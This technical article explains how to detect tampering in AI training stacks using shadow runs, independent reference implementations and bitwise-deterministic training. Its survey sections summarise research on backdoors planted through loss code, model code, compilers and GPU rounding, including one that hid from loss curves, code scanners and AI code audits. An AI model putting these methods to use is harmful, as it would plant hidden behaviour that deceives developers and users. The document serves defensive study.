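# Checking AI training for tampering with shadow runs, reference implementations and bitwise-deterministic training

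## What can be tampered with, and why two honest runs differ

Training a large AI model repeats a short cycle of arithmetic many times. Each repetition, called a training step, slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine what it does) to improve its predictions on a batch of examples. The software and hardware that run these steps are called the *training stack*. It consists of the model's own code, a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, and the compilers, communication libraries, drivers and chips beneath them. A developer writes only a small part of the stack. The rest comes from open-source projects, vendors and colleagues, and anyone who can change any part of the stack may be able to change the model.

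*Tampering* is a deliberate, hidden change to the training stack, meant to weaken the model or plant behaviour in it. The planted behaviour is often a *backdoor*, which stays dormant until an input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. One way to look for tampering is to repeat some of the training on a second stack that does not share the suspect part, and compare the results. The repeat is called a *shadow run*, and the second stack is the *reference*. Even without tampering, two stacks given the same model and data usually produce slightly different numbers, so a difference alone does not show that someone tampered with the training.

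### One training step

A training step begins with a program called the data loader, which picks a batch of examples and converts them into numbers. Text is converted into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with an index number. Someone who controls the data loader can tamper with training by swapping examples or just by changing their order. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022), a study of compiler backdoors, cites earlier work that planted a backdoor by reordering the training data.

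The batch then goes through the model layer by layer, in the *forward pass*. The model code defines the layers, the framework breaks each layer into operations, and a compiler may merge neighbouring operations and generate machine code for them. The GPU then runs a series of *kernels*, small programs that each perform one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. An altered kernel could return slightly wrong products without any change to the model code. If the model is too big for one machine, it is split across several, which pass intermediate results, called activations, to one another. *SENTINEL* (2026), a study of training across mutually untrusted machines, found that corrupted activations are as serious a threat as corrupted gradients.

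The *loss* comes next. It is a single number that measures how badly the model's outputs miss the right answers, ℓ = L(θ(x), y), where θ(x) is the output of a model with parameters θ on the input x, y is the right answer, and L is the rule for comparing the two. For a language model, the right answer is usually the next token of the text. The loss code tends to be short, but everything the model learns from the data goes through it.

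In the *backward pass*, the framework works back through the layers to compute the gradient, g = ∇ℓ, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. The backward pass uses separate kernels, so checking the forward kernels doesn't cover them.

Each group of GPUs usually computes gradients from only its own share of the batch. A communication library, such as Nvidia's NCCL, then adds up the gradients from all the groups and gives each group the total. An altered library could drop a contribution or resend an old one. *OVIG* (2026), which proposes a way to audit outsourced training, tests for violations including stale gradients and small edits to the input data.

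Last, the *optimizer* updates the parameters. The simplest rule is θ_new = θ_old − ηg, where the learning rate η scales the update. Common optimizers, such as Adam, also keep running averages of past gradients. Corrupting either the parameters or these averages would affect later steps, because each step starts from the values the previous one produced.

Drivers and chips sit underneath all of this. They can return wrong numbers through plain faults too, with no attacker anywhere.

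### Incidents so far

In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model, according to the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*. Reports had put the damage at more than $10 million and described disruption to a training system of thousands of GPUs. ByteDance denied this and said that the interference had not affected its commercial operations, including its large language models. It then sued the intern, a doctoral student, for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). The company alleges that the intern tampered with a research project's code in June and July 2024 out of dissatisfaction with how resources were allocated.

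Accounts of the target differ slightly. Insurance Journal (2024) described the suit as concerning an attack on the infrastructure for training large language models, while ByteDance's own statement said the intern was on an advertising technology team and had no experience in its AI lab. These are all one party's allegations, and few technical details are public. Still, an insider with legitimate access and a grievance, as alleged here, is an ordinary kind of attacker.

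Outsiders have got in through software packages. In December 2022, someone uploaded a package named torchtriton to the public Python index. PyTorch's nightly builds (daily test versions) depended on a package of the same name from PyTorch's own index, which contained Triton, a compiler that produces GPU kernels. The installer gave the public package precedence, so people who installed the nightly build on Linux from 25 to 30 December got the attacker's version (PyTorch, 2022). When a program imported Triton, the attacker's code collected environment variables, SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, and sent them out. Users of PyTorch's stable releases were unaffected.

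PyTorch Lightning, a library that manages the training loop, was also compromised. According to the April 2026 advisory in OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 contained code that appeared to harvest credentials. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker seeking credentials compromised LiteLLM, a library that applications use to call language models, in October 2026.

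The published accounts of these three packages describe theft and don't mention altered gradients or a planted backdoor, so they are evidence about access and only indirectly about tampering. But access is arguably what matters, because malicious code running inside a training process with the user's permissions can change what the process computes.

### Backdoors through code, compilers and hardware

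Could an attacker with that sort of access plant something without anyone noticing? Several groups have tried.

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) shows that an attacker who controls only the code that computes the loss can plant backdoors without seeing the training data, the run or the finished model. In one image classifier, a single pixel triggered the backdoor. Another model counted the faces in a photograph, as intended, but could also covertly recognise particular people. A third rated reviews as positive whenever they contained a certain name. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also found that the tests that came with three popular PyTorch codebases checked the shape of the loss but not its values.

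A more recent experiment shows that an ordinary training log may reveal little. Many models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, come with their own model code, which the user has to run. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found such code in nearly half of the site's top 60 text-generation models. The researchers hid a backdoor in model code of this kind and used it to fine-tune Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on data that contained made-up passwords and keys. The model memorised these secrets, and the attacker could later extract over 98% of them, character for character, by querying the finished model.

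The loss shown to the victim closely followed that of a clean run because the code excluded its own activity from the reported figure. Scores on the intended tasks fell by less than 3% in the main tests, but by 6% for one other pairing of model and task. Four code-scanning tools raised no alert. Gemini 3 Pro audited the code 20 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 10 times. Neither identified a backdoor, and both treated the code as unconventional engineering.

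The attack did leave traces elsewhere. Training took 13.8% longer and, more importantly, the gradients were different, as they had to be for the model to learn anything extra. Li and colleagues note that two runs with similar loss curves can have different parameters, and they suggest that monitoring the size of each layer's updates might catch the attack. A shadow run without the altered model code would have produced different gradients from the first affected step onwards.

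Sabotage may be harder to notice than a backdoor. *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes an attack, through the training code or a compromised library, that aims to make a model 1 to 3 percentage points less accurate. The attack leaves no trigger to find, and the developer sees a working but slightly disappointing model, with no untampered model to compare it with.

Three other studies concern what happens after training, so they apply less directly to shadow runs. Clifford and colleagues used a malicious compiler to insert a backdoor while preparing a finished model for deployment. The backdoor worked every time and did not change the outputs on clean inputs. The trigger for the text version was a pattern that never occurs in Wikipedia, so testing on ordinary text would not have set it off. Repeating the training would not reveal this backdoor, because the training was honest. But training uses compilers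 too, and Clifford and colleagues note that this stage has its own vulnerabilities.

In the other two studies, the attacker tampered with the model and left the infrastructure alone. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, first compared models before and after compilation with three standard, unmodified compilers. The outputs never matched exactly. The largest differences were between about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹², and the predicted label stayed the same for all 100 random inputs per model. Chen and colleagues then built models that amplified these differences, which an engineer would normally dismiss. The models were harmless before compilation and backdoored afterwards, and the attack had a 100% success rate. They also searched 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, none of them built for this attack, and in 31 they found inputs that changed the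 prediction after compilation.

In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) similarly manipulated image classifiers so that a chosen picture got one label on one Nvidia GPU and another label on a different model of GPU. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, this worked more than 94% of the time for every pair of GPUs except one. That pair produced bit-for-bit identical results on one of the classifiers.

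A difference of 10⁻⁶ is usually dangerous only if someone has first shaped the model so that the difference matters. Still, both results show that "it's only rounding" is a weaker excuse than it sounds. Knowing where the rounding comes from helps in judging how much weaker.

### Rounding, and the order of addition

A computer stores most of the numbers in a neural network in *floating point*, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, some bits hold the exponent, which sets the scale, and the rest hold the fraction, which sets the precision. The leading digit of an ordinary value is always 1, so the format omits it, which leaves room for one more bit of precision. Training mixes several formats because shorter numbers take less memory and move through the chip faster.

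| Format | Sign, exponent and fraction bits | Significant bits | Next number above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | 24 | 1.00000012 |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | 8 | 1.0078125 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1, 4, 3 | 4 | 1.125 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1, 5, 2 | 3 | 1.25 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1, 2, 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

BF16 covers about the same range as FP32 but with far fewer values. FP8 comes in two versions, one with more precision and one with more range. FP4 can represent only zero and the values 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with either sign, which is too coarse to use by itself. A common remedy is MXFP4, which gives each block of 32 numbers a shared scale factor that is a power of two. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *CertiSum* that the MXFP4 specification fixes what the stored numbers mean but leaves the rounding and order of the sums to the chip or library maker, so two compliant products can return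 different bits.

When the exact result of an addition falls between two representable numbers, the hardware has to pick one. Usually it picks the nearer, and in a tie the one whose last bit is 0. Take BF16 and add 256, 1 and 1. Between 256 and 512 the format has room only for even numbers, because eight significant bits are enough to count in twos at that size and no finer. The exact value of 256 + 1 is 257, halfway between 256 and 258. The tie goes to 256. Adding the second 1 runs into the same tie, so

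(256 + 1) + 1 = 256.

If the two small numbers come first, 1 + 1 is exactly 2, and 258 is representable, so

256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

Both computations followed the rules, but their results differ by nearly 1% because floating-point addition is not *associative*, meaning that the way the numbers are grouped affects the sum. Chips generally reduce this error by multiplying in a short format and adding in FP32, but the same problem occurs in FP32 at 16,777,216 (2²⁴), where adding 1 changes nothing.

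The number of possible answers grows quickly. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example with eight numbers, four positive and their negatives, whose true sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

In a neural network, every entry in a matrix product is a sum, often of thousands of terms, and the gradient is a sum over examples and then over GPUs. These sums are called *reductions*. The order of addition depends on how the kernel and the communication library divide the work, which depends on the chip, the software version, the batch size and the number of GPUs. Möller and colleagues computed a quantity whose true value is 1 on two different GPUs. An Nvidia A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905, because they ran kernels that grouped the terms differently. During training, a discrepancy like this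 enters the parameters and carries into later steps.

Rounding differences may also help explain the thin tests that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found. They observed that GPU results vary with the hardware and with randomness in the operating system, which makes exact values hard to test. Besides causing trouble for honest developers, this variation makes an attacker's changes somewhat harder to detect.

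### Four properties of a computation

People often call a computation "deterministic" without saying what they are holding fixed. There are four separate properties that matter here.

*Run-to-run determinism* means that the same stack in the same configuration gives the same bits every time. GPUs can achieve this even though they run thousands of small tasks that finish in no guaranteed order. Thinking Machines repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits each time. Some operations, however, add numbers in whatever order they arrive, and these must be removed before a whole training run will repeat exactly.

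*Batch invariance* means that the result for one input does not depend on what else the chip processes with it. Thinking Machines multiplied a single row by a matrix on a GPU, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows. Mathematically, the other rows should make no difference, but the two answers differed by as much as 1,669, in sums of 4,096 products of up to a million each. The program gives the same discrepancy every time it runs on the same setup, so it is deterministic from run to run but not batch-invariant.

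*Layout invariance* means that the bits do not depend on how the work is divided among GPUs. Rhyner and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on two GPUs and then on four. Repeating a run on two GPUs reproduced it exactly. Moving to four GPUs changed some of the model's predicted tokens, even before any training, and changed 18 times as many in MXFP4 as in BF16.

*Hardware invariance* means that a computation produces the same bits on chips of different models or vendors. Fixing the order of addition is not enough to guarantee this, because chips from different vendors round the intermediate results of low-precision multiplications differently, as Rhyner and colleagues explain.

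Which property a developer needs depends on the shadow run. Repeating a step on the same machines in the same configuration requires only run-to-run determinism. Repeating it on a smaller cluster requires layout invariance, and usually batch invariance too, because each GPU handles a different share of the examples. Checking it against a reference implementation on another vendor's chips requires hardware invariance. None of these four properties shows that the computation is correct, because a tampered stack can have all of them and produce the same bad model every time.

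### Three strengths of comparison

The loosest way to compare two runs is by overall behaviour, such as loss curves, benchmark scores and perhaps a sample of outputs. This requires only that both stacks can train the model, and it will catch a crude failure, but it is weak against a careful attacker. Li and colleagues' backdoor left the loss curve looking normal, and a developer might attribute a performance drop of 1 to 3 points, as in *(A)iSpy*, to an unlucky random seed.

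A stricter method compares the numbers inside the computation, such as activations, gradients or updated parameters, and accepts any difference below a set limit, the *tolerance*. Both runs must then use the same data in the same order and the same random choices. In *SENTINEL*'s experiments, attacks that escaped detection had a negligible effect on training, which suggests that a good tolerance also limits the damage an attacker can do. But part of the evidence is loss curves, which don't necessarily reveal a backdoor. Chen and colleagues used differences of a millionth or less to take full control of a model's answers, though only after preparing the model for it. Rhyner and colleagues also warn that the usual tolerances for testing kernels may accept many incorrect ones.

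The strictest comparison requires every bit to match. A single differing bit counts as a mismatch, so there is no tolerance that tampering could stay within. Two machines can also compare a short *fingerprint* computed from the data instead of the data itself. However, honest stacks must also match exactly, which they will do only if they have whichever of the four properties the shadow run requires. Without that property, even the first reduction or a harmless PyTorch update may raise a false alarm.

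## Choosing a reference that does not share the suspect part

Comparing two runs can reveal only what differs between them. Suppose someone alters a matrix-multiplication kernel so that it returns slightly wrong products for certain inputs. If the developer replays the run on the same stack, the altered kernel returns the same wrong products, and the two runs match bit for bit. To detect the alteration, the developer needs to compare the original run with one that doesn't use the altered kernel.

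The run being checked must also include the suspect part, which is easier to overlook. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ByteDance uses to debug its training runs. In one case, a hardware fault appeared in a run on 1,024 machines but not when engineers replayed the job on 512, because the faulty machine was not among them. Comparing two such replays would not have revealed the fault, but comparing a replay with values saved from the original run could have shown a difference. A developer who wants this kind of check therefore has to save some values during the real training. Those values are also needed to catch tampering that switches itself off during tests, because it could be inactive in every replay.

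A reference that shares the suspect part can still reveal random errors. If a kernel has a race condition, its result depends on which of several parallel tasks finishes first, so two runs on the same stack can give different results. But an attacker can prevent such differences by making the alteration deterministic.

### The candidates, from least to most independent

If the suspect stack is PyTorch on Nvidia GPUs, the easiest reference is the same software on other machines. This can expose a defective chip, or a single host on which someone has replaced a driver, but not anything that every machine received from the same installation image. A fresh installation may not help either. During the torchtriton attack, anyone who set up a new machine with PyTorch's nightly build would have installed the attacker's package again.

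An older release doesn't contain changes made to the code since. For the two compromised versions of PyTorch Lightning, an earlier version would have been a reasonable reference. But some problems are very old. ByteDance engineers spent five days investigating an unexplained change in the size of the gradients in one large run. The cause was a race condition that, according to Zhou and colleagues, had been in a PyTorch kernel for seven years, so almost any release the engineers might have picked for comparison had the same bug.

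Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, also points out that software written long before the suspect part existed is unlikely to contain code aimed at it. This works best if the old software and the suspect part have no common ancestor. The developer also has to be sure that the old copy really is old, because an attacker could have tampered with the archive it came from. Wheeler therefore prefers protected copies of the original media to a fresh download.

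Swapping a single kernel is a narrower test. A developer who suspects cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of matrix operations, can run the same multiplication through a kernel written in Triton and compare the products. Since everything else stays the same, a mismatch is easy to trace to the kernels. For the same reason, the test doesn't check the data loader, the loss code, the optimizer or the driver. If the same compiler built both kernels, an altered compiler could also affect both.

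Rewriting the model in another framework, such as JAX, replaces much more, including the model code, the loss, the optimizer and the code that derives the gradients. It would expose malicious model code like that of Li and colleagues if the developer worked from a description of the architecture instead of translating the suspect code line by line. The two runs usually still share the data loader, because they need the same batches.

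Software testers already compare frameworks to find ordinary bugs. *Differential testing for machine learning* (Herbold and Tunkel, 2022) cites several tools that do this for deep learning, including CRADLE, which found errors by running the same networks on frameworks such as TensorFlow and Theano. Herbold and Tunkel tried the idea on older methods, such as decision trees, using four libraries written by separate teams in four programming languages. They often could not configure two libraries to do the same thing. When they could, the results deviated so much that they could avoid many failures only by using a lenient test, which checked whether the predicted classes differed by a statistically significant amount.

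Neural networks are easier to compare because the user of a framework has to specify the layers, the loss and the optimizer. Even so, Zhou and colleagues found that Megatron and FSDP, two systems for dividing training among GPUs, used different rules for which positions to leave out of the loss, though no one had tampered with either. The less two implementations share, the more legitimate differences like this a developer has to track down before the comparison is useful.

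Running the reference on another vendor's chips replaces the vendor libraries, the driver and the chip itself, which a change of framework leaves in place. The framework can stay the same, since PyTorch also runs on AMD GPUs. But PyTorch produces many of its AMD kernels by automatically translating the source code of the Nvidia versions, so an alteration in that source could affect both.

The most independent reference is plain, slow code that someone writes from the mathematical specification without looking at the production version. It runs on an ordinary processor, with no GPU libraries and no communication between chips. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation on compromised compilers, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, notes that a program used only for checking can be slow and support only the features the check needs, which makes it easier to verify. The program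 can even be kept secret, so that an attacker can't prepare for it.

Plain code is too slow for anything but single operations and very small models. Simple references are also often unavailable. Only 4 of the 20 production failures that Zhou and colleagues studied had a version that could run on a single GPU without special adaptation. Plain code also shares the specification, the training data and any common configuration files with the code it checks, so if someone has poisoned the data, both runs will learn from the poisoned data.

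### Which layers two stacks share

The ranking is approximate because a new framework and a new chip replace different layers. The table shows the components that five stacks typically use. XLA is the compiler that JAX uses, and a TPU is Google's own AI chip.

| Layer | PyTorch, Nvidia GPU | JAX, Nvidia GPU | PyTorch, AMD GPU | JAX, Google TPU | Plain code, CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deriving gradients | PyTorch | JAX | PyTorch | JAX | Separate code |
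| Matrix multiplication | cuBLAS, Triton | cuBLAS, Triton | rocBLAS, hipBLASLt, Triton | XLA | Separate code |
| Other operations | cuDNN, PyTorch kernels, Triton | cuDNN, XLA, Triton | MIOpen, PyTorch kernels, Triton | XLA | Separate code |
| Communication | NCCL | NCCL | RCCL | TPU software | None |
| Driver and chip | Nvidia | Nvidia | AMD | Google | CPU maker |
| Data and configuration | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |

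On Nvidia GPUs, PyTorch and JAX can both call cuBLAS, cuDNN and NCCL and generate kernels with Triton. A team that checks one framework against the other on the same GPUs tests the frameworks but not the shared libraries that do most of the arithmetic. JAX on TPUs is a much better reference for PyTorch on Nvidia GPUs, though how closely the two stacks agree in practice is a separate question.

Two stacks can use separate copies of the same project. XLA is built with its own copy of Triton's source code, so a malicious package like torchtriton would have reached PyTorch but not JAX. A malicious change to Triton's source could eventually reach both. AMD's RCCL is derived from NCCL, so those two also share some code.

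Zhou and colleagues fix the behaviour of components including cuBLAS, cuDNN and NCCL before comparing runs. The other entries describe common configurations, which change with versions and settings, so a developer should list the libraries each process has actually loaded before relying on a particular pair of stacks.

### Wheeler's answer to the compromised compiler

Computer security has an older version of this problem. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described a compiler that secretly added a backdoor whenever it compiled the login program. When it compiled its own source code, it added the code for both behaviors to the new compiler. Thompson could then delete the malicious lines from the source. The source would look clean, but compiling it with the altered compiler would produce another compiler with the same behaviors, just as a replay that uses an altered kernel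 reproduces the alteration. According to Wheeler, Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it.

Wheeler's remedy, *diverse double-compiling*, brings in a second compiler. Call the suspect compiler A, its supposed source code s, and the second compiler T. In the simplest case, where A is supposed to have compiled itself, the steps are:

1. Compile s with A. The result should be identical to A. If it isn't, the build is not repeatable, and that needs fixing first.
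2. Compile s with T. The result, B, will have different bits from A, because a different compiler produced it. But if s really is the source of A, B should behave exactly as A is supposed to.
3. Compile s with B. Since B should behave like A, the result should now be identical to A, bit for bit.

A never runs in steps 2 and 3, so it can't influence them. A match shows that the source code accurately describes A, provided T does not contain the same malicious code.

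Wheeler demonstrated this with tcc, a small C compiler, as the suspect and the much larger GCC as the second compiler. At first the files did not match. After a lot of work, Wheeler traced the differences to a bug in how tcc converted certain 8-bit numbers and to two bytes of memory that tcc never set. Once both problems were fixed, the files matched bit for bit. Wheeler's dissertation also applies the method to GCC and to a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler, where it detected the corruption.

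Much of this reasoning carries over to training. To avoid detection, an attacker has to alter both stacks so that they go wrong in exactly the same way, usually without knowing which reference the developer will choose. The reference can have flaws, or even contain malicious code, as long as it doesn't go wrong in the same way as the stack being checked. Wheeler also explains that keeping the second compiler as a check is better than switching to it, because after a switch the attacker would again have only one compiler to subvert.

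The exact match is harder to reproduce in AI training because it depends on step 3, in which two builds of the same source code do the same job. Training on an Nvidia GPU and on a TPU has no such step, because the two stacks run different code and round differently.

A developer could, however, use Wheeler's method on the parts of the training stack with public source code, such as PyTorch, Triton and NCCL. Wheeler suggests widening the definition of "compiler" to cover whatever software is in doubt. The method won't work for cuBLAS or cuDNN unless Nvidia applies it or gives someone the source. Chips are even harder to check because it is difficult to establish that two of them are identical. The method also doesn't detect malicious source code. If someone had written Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's backdoor openly into the loss code, the compiled program would still match its source.

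The test also has the advantage of using the only input that matters, the compiler's source code. Replaying a recorded training step has the same advantage, because the reference receives the same batch and parameters as the production stack. Testing on a small model does not, because an altered kernel could check the size of the matrices and compute correctly whenever they are small.

### Do separate programmers make separate mistakes?

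In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Engineers have long hoped that versions written by different people would fail in different ways. If each version fails with probability p and the failures are independent, all N versions fail on the same input with probability pᴺ. Three versions that each fail on one input in a thousand would then all fail together on one in a billion.

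*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be included. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random cases and compared their outputs with those of a carefully tested 28th version.

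Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 126 cases, a figure that follows from the published test statistic (z = 100.51). On two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and every shared fault in the preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities.

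In one of the shared mistakes, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This works in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make the answer wrong in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson attributed the mistake to a poor understanding of numerical analysis, not to the specification. Two people who write GPU kernels could make the same sort of mistake.

The experiment was controversial among supporters of the technique, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, concludes that at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software needs, no experiment can justify the assumption that separate versions fail independently.

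Wheeler thinks shared mistakes don't undermine the use of an independent reference against tampering, at least for compilers. The 1986 programmers were all trying to do the same thing and sometimes failed in the same way. A malicious compiler is written to do something else, and an honest programmer is extremely unlikely to write the same elaborate backdoor by accident. This seems right for a backdoor in a training stack too. Two honest stacks may share a bug that the comparison will miss, but that bug would be an accident rather than tampering.

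A separately written reference is less reliable for catching sabotage. An attacker who only wants to make a model slightly worse could choose an alteration that looks like a common mistake, such as a mishandled boundary case, and whoever wrote the reference might have made the same mistake innocently. Comparing the two could then miss the alteration. This would be much less useful for planting a backdoor, because a backdoor has to do something specific.

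The number of versions matters less here than in N-version programming, where a voting system needs at least three to outvote a bad one. Two are enough to detect tampering, though a third can help show which version is wrong.

### References written by AI models

The traditional objection to writing multiple independent versions of a program was cost. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) notes that N versions cost about N times as much as one. AI coding tools have lowered that cost. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) gives the example of chardet, a Python library that its maintainer rewrote with an AI agent in about five working days. An automated comparison found less than 1.3% structural overlap with earlier versions. However, two programs can look very different and still fail on the same inputs.

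Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems in place of students. They used combinations of five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs from the original specification. Of these, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and were then tested on a million random cases. Two or more programs failed on the same case in 429 cases, compared with the 115.36 expected if failures were independent. Failures were shared across programming languages and coding tools, and many came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

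That is 3.7 times the expected number, compared with about ten times in 1986. The two ratios depend on how reliable the individual programs were, so they don't show that AI models are more independent than students. Still, the extra versions helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote of three failed 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 (68%) never failed.

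A larger study found a smaller benefit. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt. To measure how much voting helped, they divided the actual gain in reliability by the gain that independent failures would have allowed:

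effectiveness = (R_vote − R_single) / (R_independent − R_single)

Here R_single is the average reliability of the individual programs, R_vote is the reliability of their majority vote, and R_independent is what the vote's reliability would be if the programs failed independently. A value of 1 means voting helped as much as it would have with independent failures. The value was 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five, and it fell below 0.3 when all the programs came from the same model. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. The choice of model mattered much more than the language or the prompt.

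AI models have made separate implementations easier to produce, but these are less independent than their separate origins suggest. The obvious precaution is to have a different model from the one that wrote the production code write the reference, working from the specification without seeing that code. Asking the same model for a version in another programming language would probably add little independence.

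Neither study tested GPU kernels or deliberate tampering. Tampering adds a further risk when one AI model writes both the production kernel and its reference. Someone who had compromised that shared model, or the tool through which the developer uses it, could put the same alteration in both. Wheeler's reassurance that nobody writes the same backdoor twice by accident doesn't cover this case, because the duplication would be deliberate.

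### Proposals for reproducible and redundant builds

Hatta proposes that anyone should be able to rebuild an AI system bit for bit from declared inputs, including the code, data, settings, software and hardware. The proposal is modeled on the *reproducible builds* movement in free software, in which projects such as Debian let outsiders check that a program came from its published source. Hatta argues that nobody can audit a trillion-parameter model by reading it, so the only available audit is to verify that the declared inputs produce that model. This is an academic proposal, not official security guidance, and Hatta acknowledges that retraining a large model is very expensive.

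Existing definitions of open AI do not require exact reproducibility. The Open Source AI Definition, which the Open Source Initiative published in 2024, requires enough information for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The top tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework goes further, requiring the raw training data, intermediate checkpoints and logs. Hatta points out that even with these materials, retraining would not guarantee identical parameters. The checkpoints could still help detect tampering, since a checker could start from one and replay only the steps that follow.

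Wheeler's recommendations for compilers would also suit the closed libraries in a training stack quite well. Suppliers would record everything needed to rebuild their software exactly. A trusted organisation could then do the double compilation and publish fingerprints of the programs that passed, without releasing the source code. Governments could make this a condition for using a compiler in critical systems.

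Both kinds of check are necessary because they catch different attackers. Rebuilding a model from clean copies of the declared software would expose someone who had secretly altered the copy on the original cluster. But if the software was already malicious when its supplier released it, the rebuild would reproduce the malicious model exactly, and only a stack without that software could reveal the tampering.

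## Running small mirrored models on two stacks

Training a large model again on an independent stack would roughly double the compute bill. A *mirrored small run* is much cheaper. The production stack and the reference stack each train the same small model, with the same recipe and data in the same order, and the developer compares the results. Even a model with 50 million parameters can exercise the production loss code, the optimizer and many of the kernels.

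### What has to match

The comparison is useful only if both sides do the same calculation. Giving them the same random *seed*, the number from which a program generates its random choices, isn't enough. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that the company Gensyn trained so that outsiders could re-run any step. It notes that an ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different random sequences from one seed. OPEN-1B therefore uses a *counter-based* generator, which computes the i-th random number directly from the seed and i.

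For a small model, it is simpler to generate the initial parameters once and load the same file into both stacks. The file should come from the reference stack or a third machine, because if the production stack generated it, any tampered parameters would be loaded into both stacks. The production stack's own initialisation code then needs a separate check.

The data order needs similar care, since an ordinary data loader may change it when the number of GPUs changes. OPEN-1B's loader first defines one fixed sequence of text windows, W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on, then divides it among R GPUs so that GPU r takes window W_m if m mod R = r. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) tested combinations of architectural improvements on small models and confirmed that runs received identical batches by comparing fingerprints of the first batch. A developer worried about tampering should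 fingerprint every batch, because an attacker could swap examples after the first. Two separately written data loaders should agree exactly, because tokens are whole numbers and need no rounding.

The optimizer must also start in the same state. Adam's running averages start at zero in a new run, but a run that starts from a checkpoint has to restore them, along with the step counter and the positions in the data and the learning-rate schedule. In one failure that Zhou and colleagues diagnosed, two variables had the same name, which reset the optimizer's step counter when training resumed. In another, a training library took an extra optimizer step during set-up.

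Both sides also need the same precision policy, meaning which values they keep in BF16, FP32 or a shorter format, and where they convert between formats. Two of ByteDance's stacks drifted slightly apart because they rounded to BF16 at different points in one normalisation layer.

The two stacks may differ in their kernels, how a compiler merges those kernels, the communication library, the number of GPUs and the chips. They must differ in the parts under suspicion, so their results will not match exactly.

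### What to record

Both sides should save the training loss at every step and, at intervals, the loss on a fixed set of held-out text. In a single run, the training loss goes up and down with the mix of web pages, code and mathematics in each batch. Mirrored runs use the same batches, so most of this variation disappears when the developer subtracts one curve from the other.

The loss alone would have missed Li and colleagues' backdoor, so it helps to also record the size of each layer's gradient and parameter update. Gradients should be recorded before *clipping*, the step that scales down unusually large ones. In an early OPEN-1B run, the size of the overall gradient began to creep upwards after about 116 billion tokens. Donaghy and colleagues traced this to an attention kernel that returned zero gradients for one branch of the calculation, while a parameter elsewhere grew steadily to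 compensate. A separate record for that branch would have shown the zeros, probably well before the total looked odd.

### How much honest runs vary

*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, 2026) lists three sources of noise in the held-out loss: the order of the data, the initial parameters and the limited amount of held-out text. Using the same held-out text on both stacks removes most of the noise from the limited text. Researchers measure the other two by repeating a run with different seeds and calculating the standard deviation of the final loss.

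They usually give the loss in *nats*. A model whose loss is 0.001 nats lower than another's typically gives the right next token a probability about 0.1% higher.

Sengupta trained models with about 51 million active parameters on 300 million tokens each and found a standard deviation of 0.0036 nats between seeds. An earlier estimate, inferred from the spread of the experimental effects without repeating any runs, was nearly six times as high. Repeating the runs is the safer way to measure noise.

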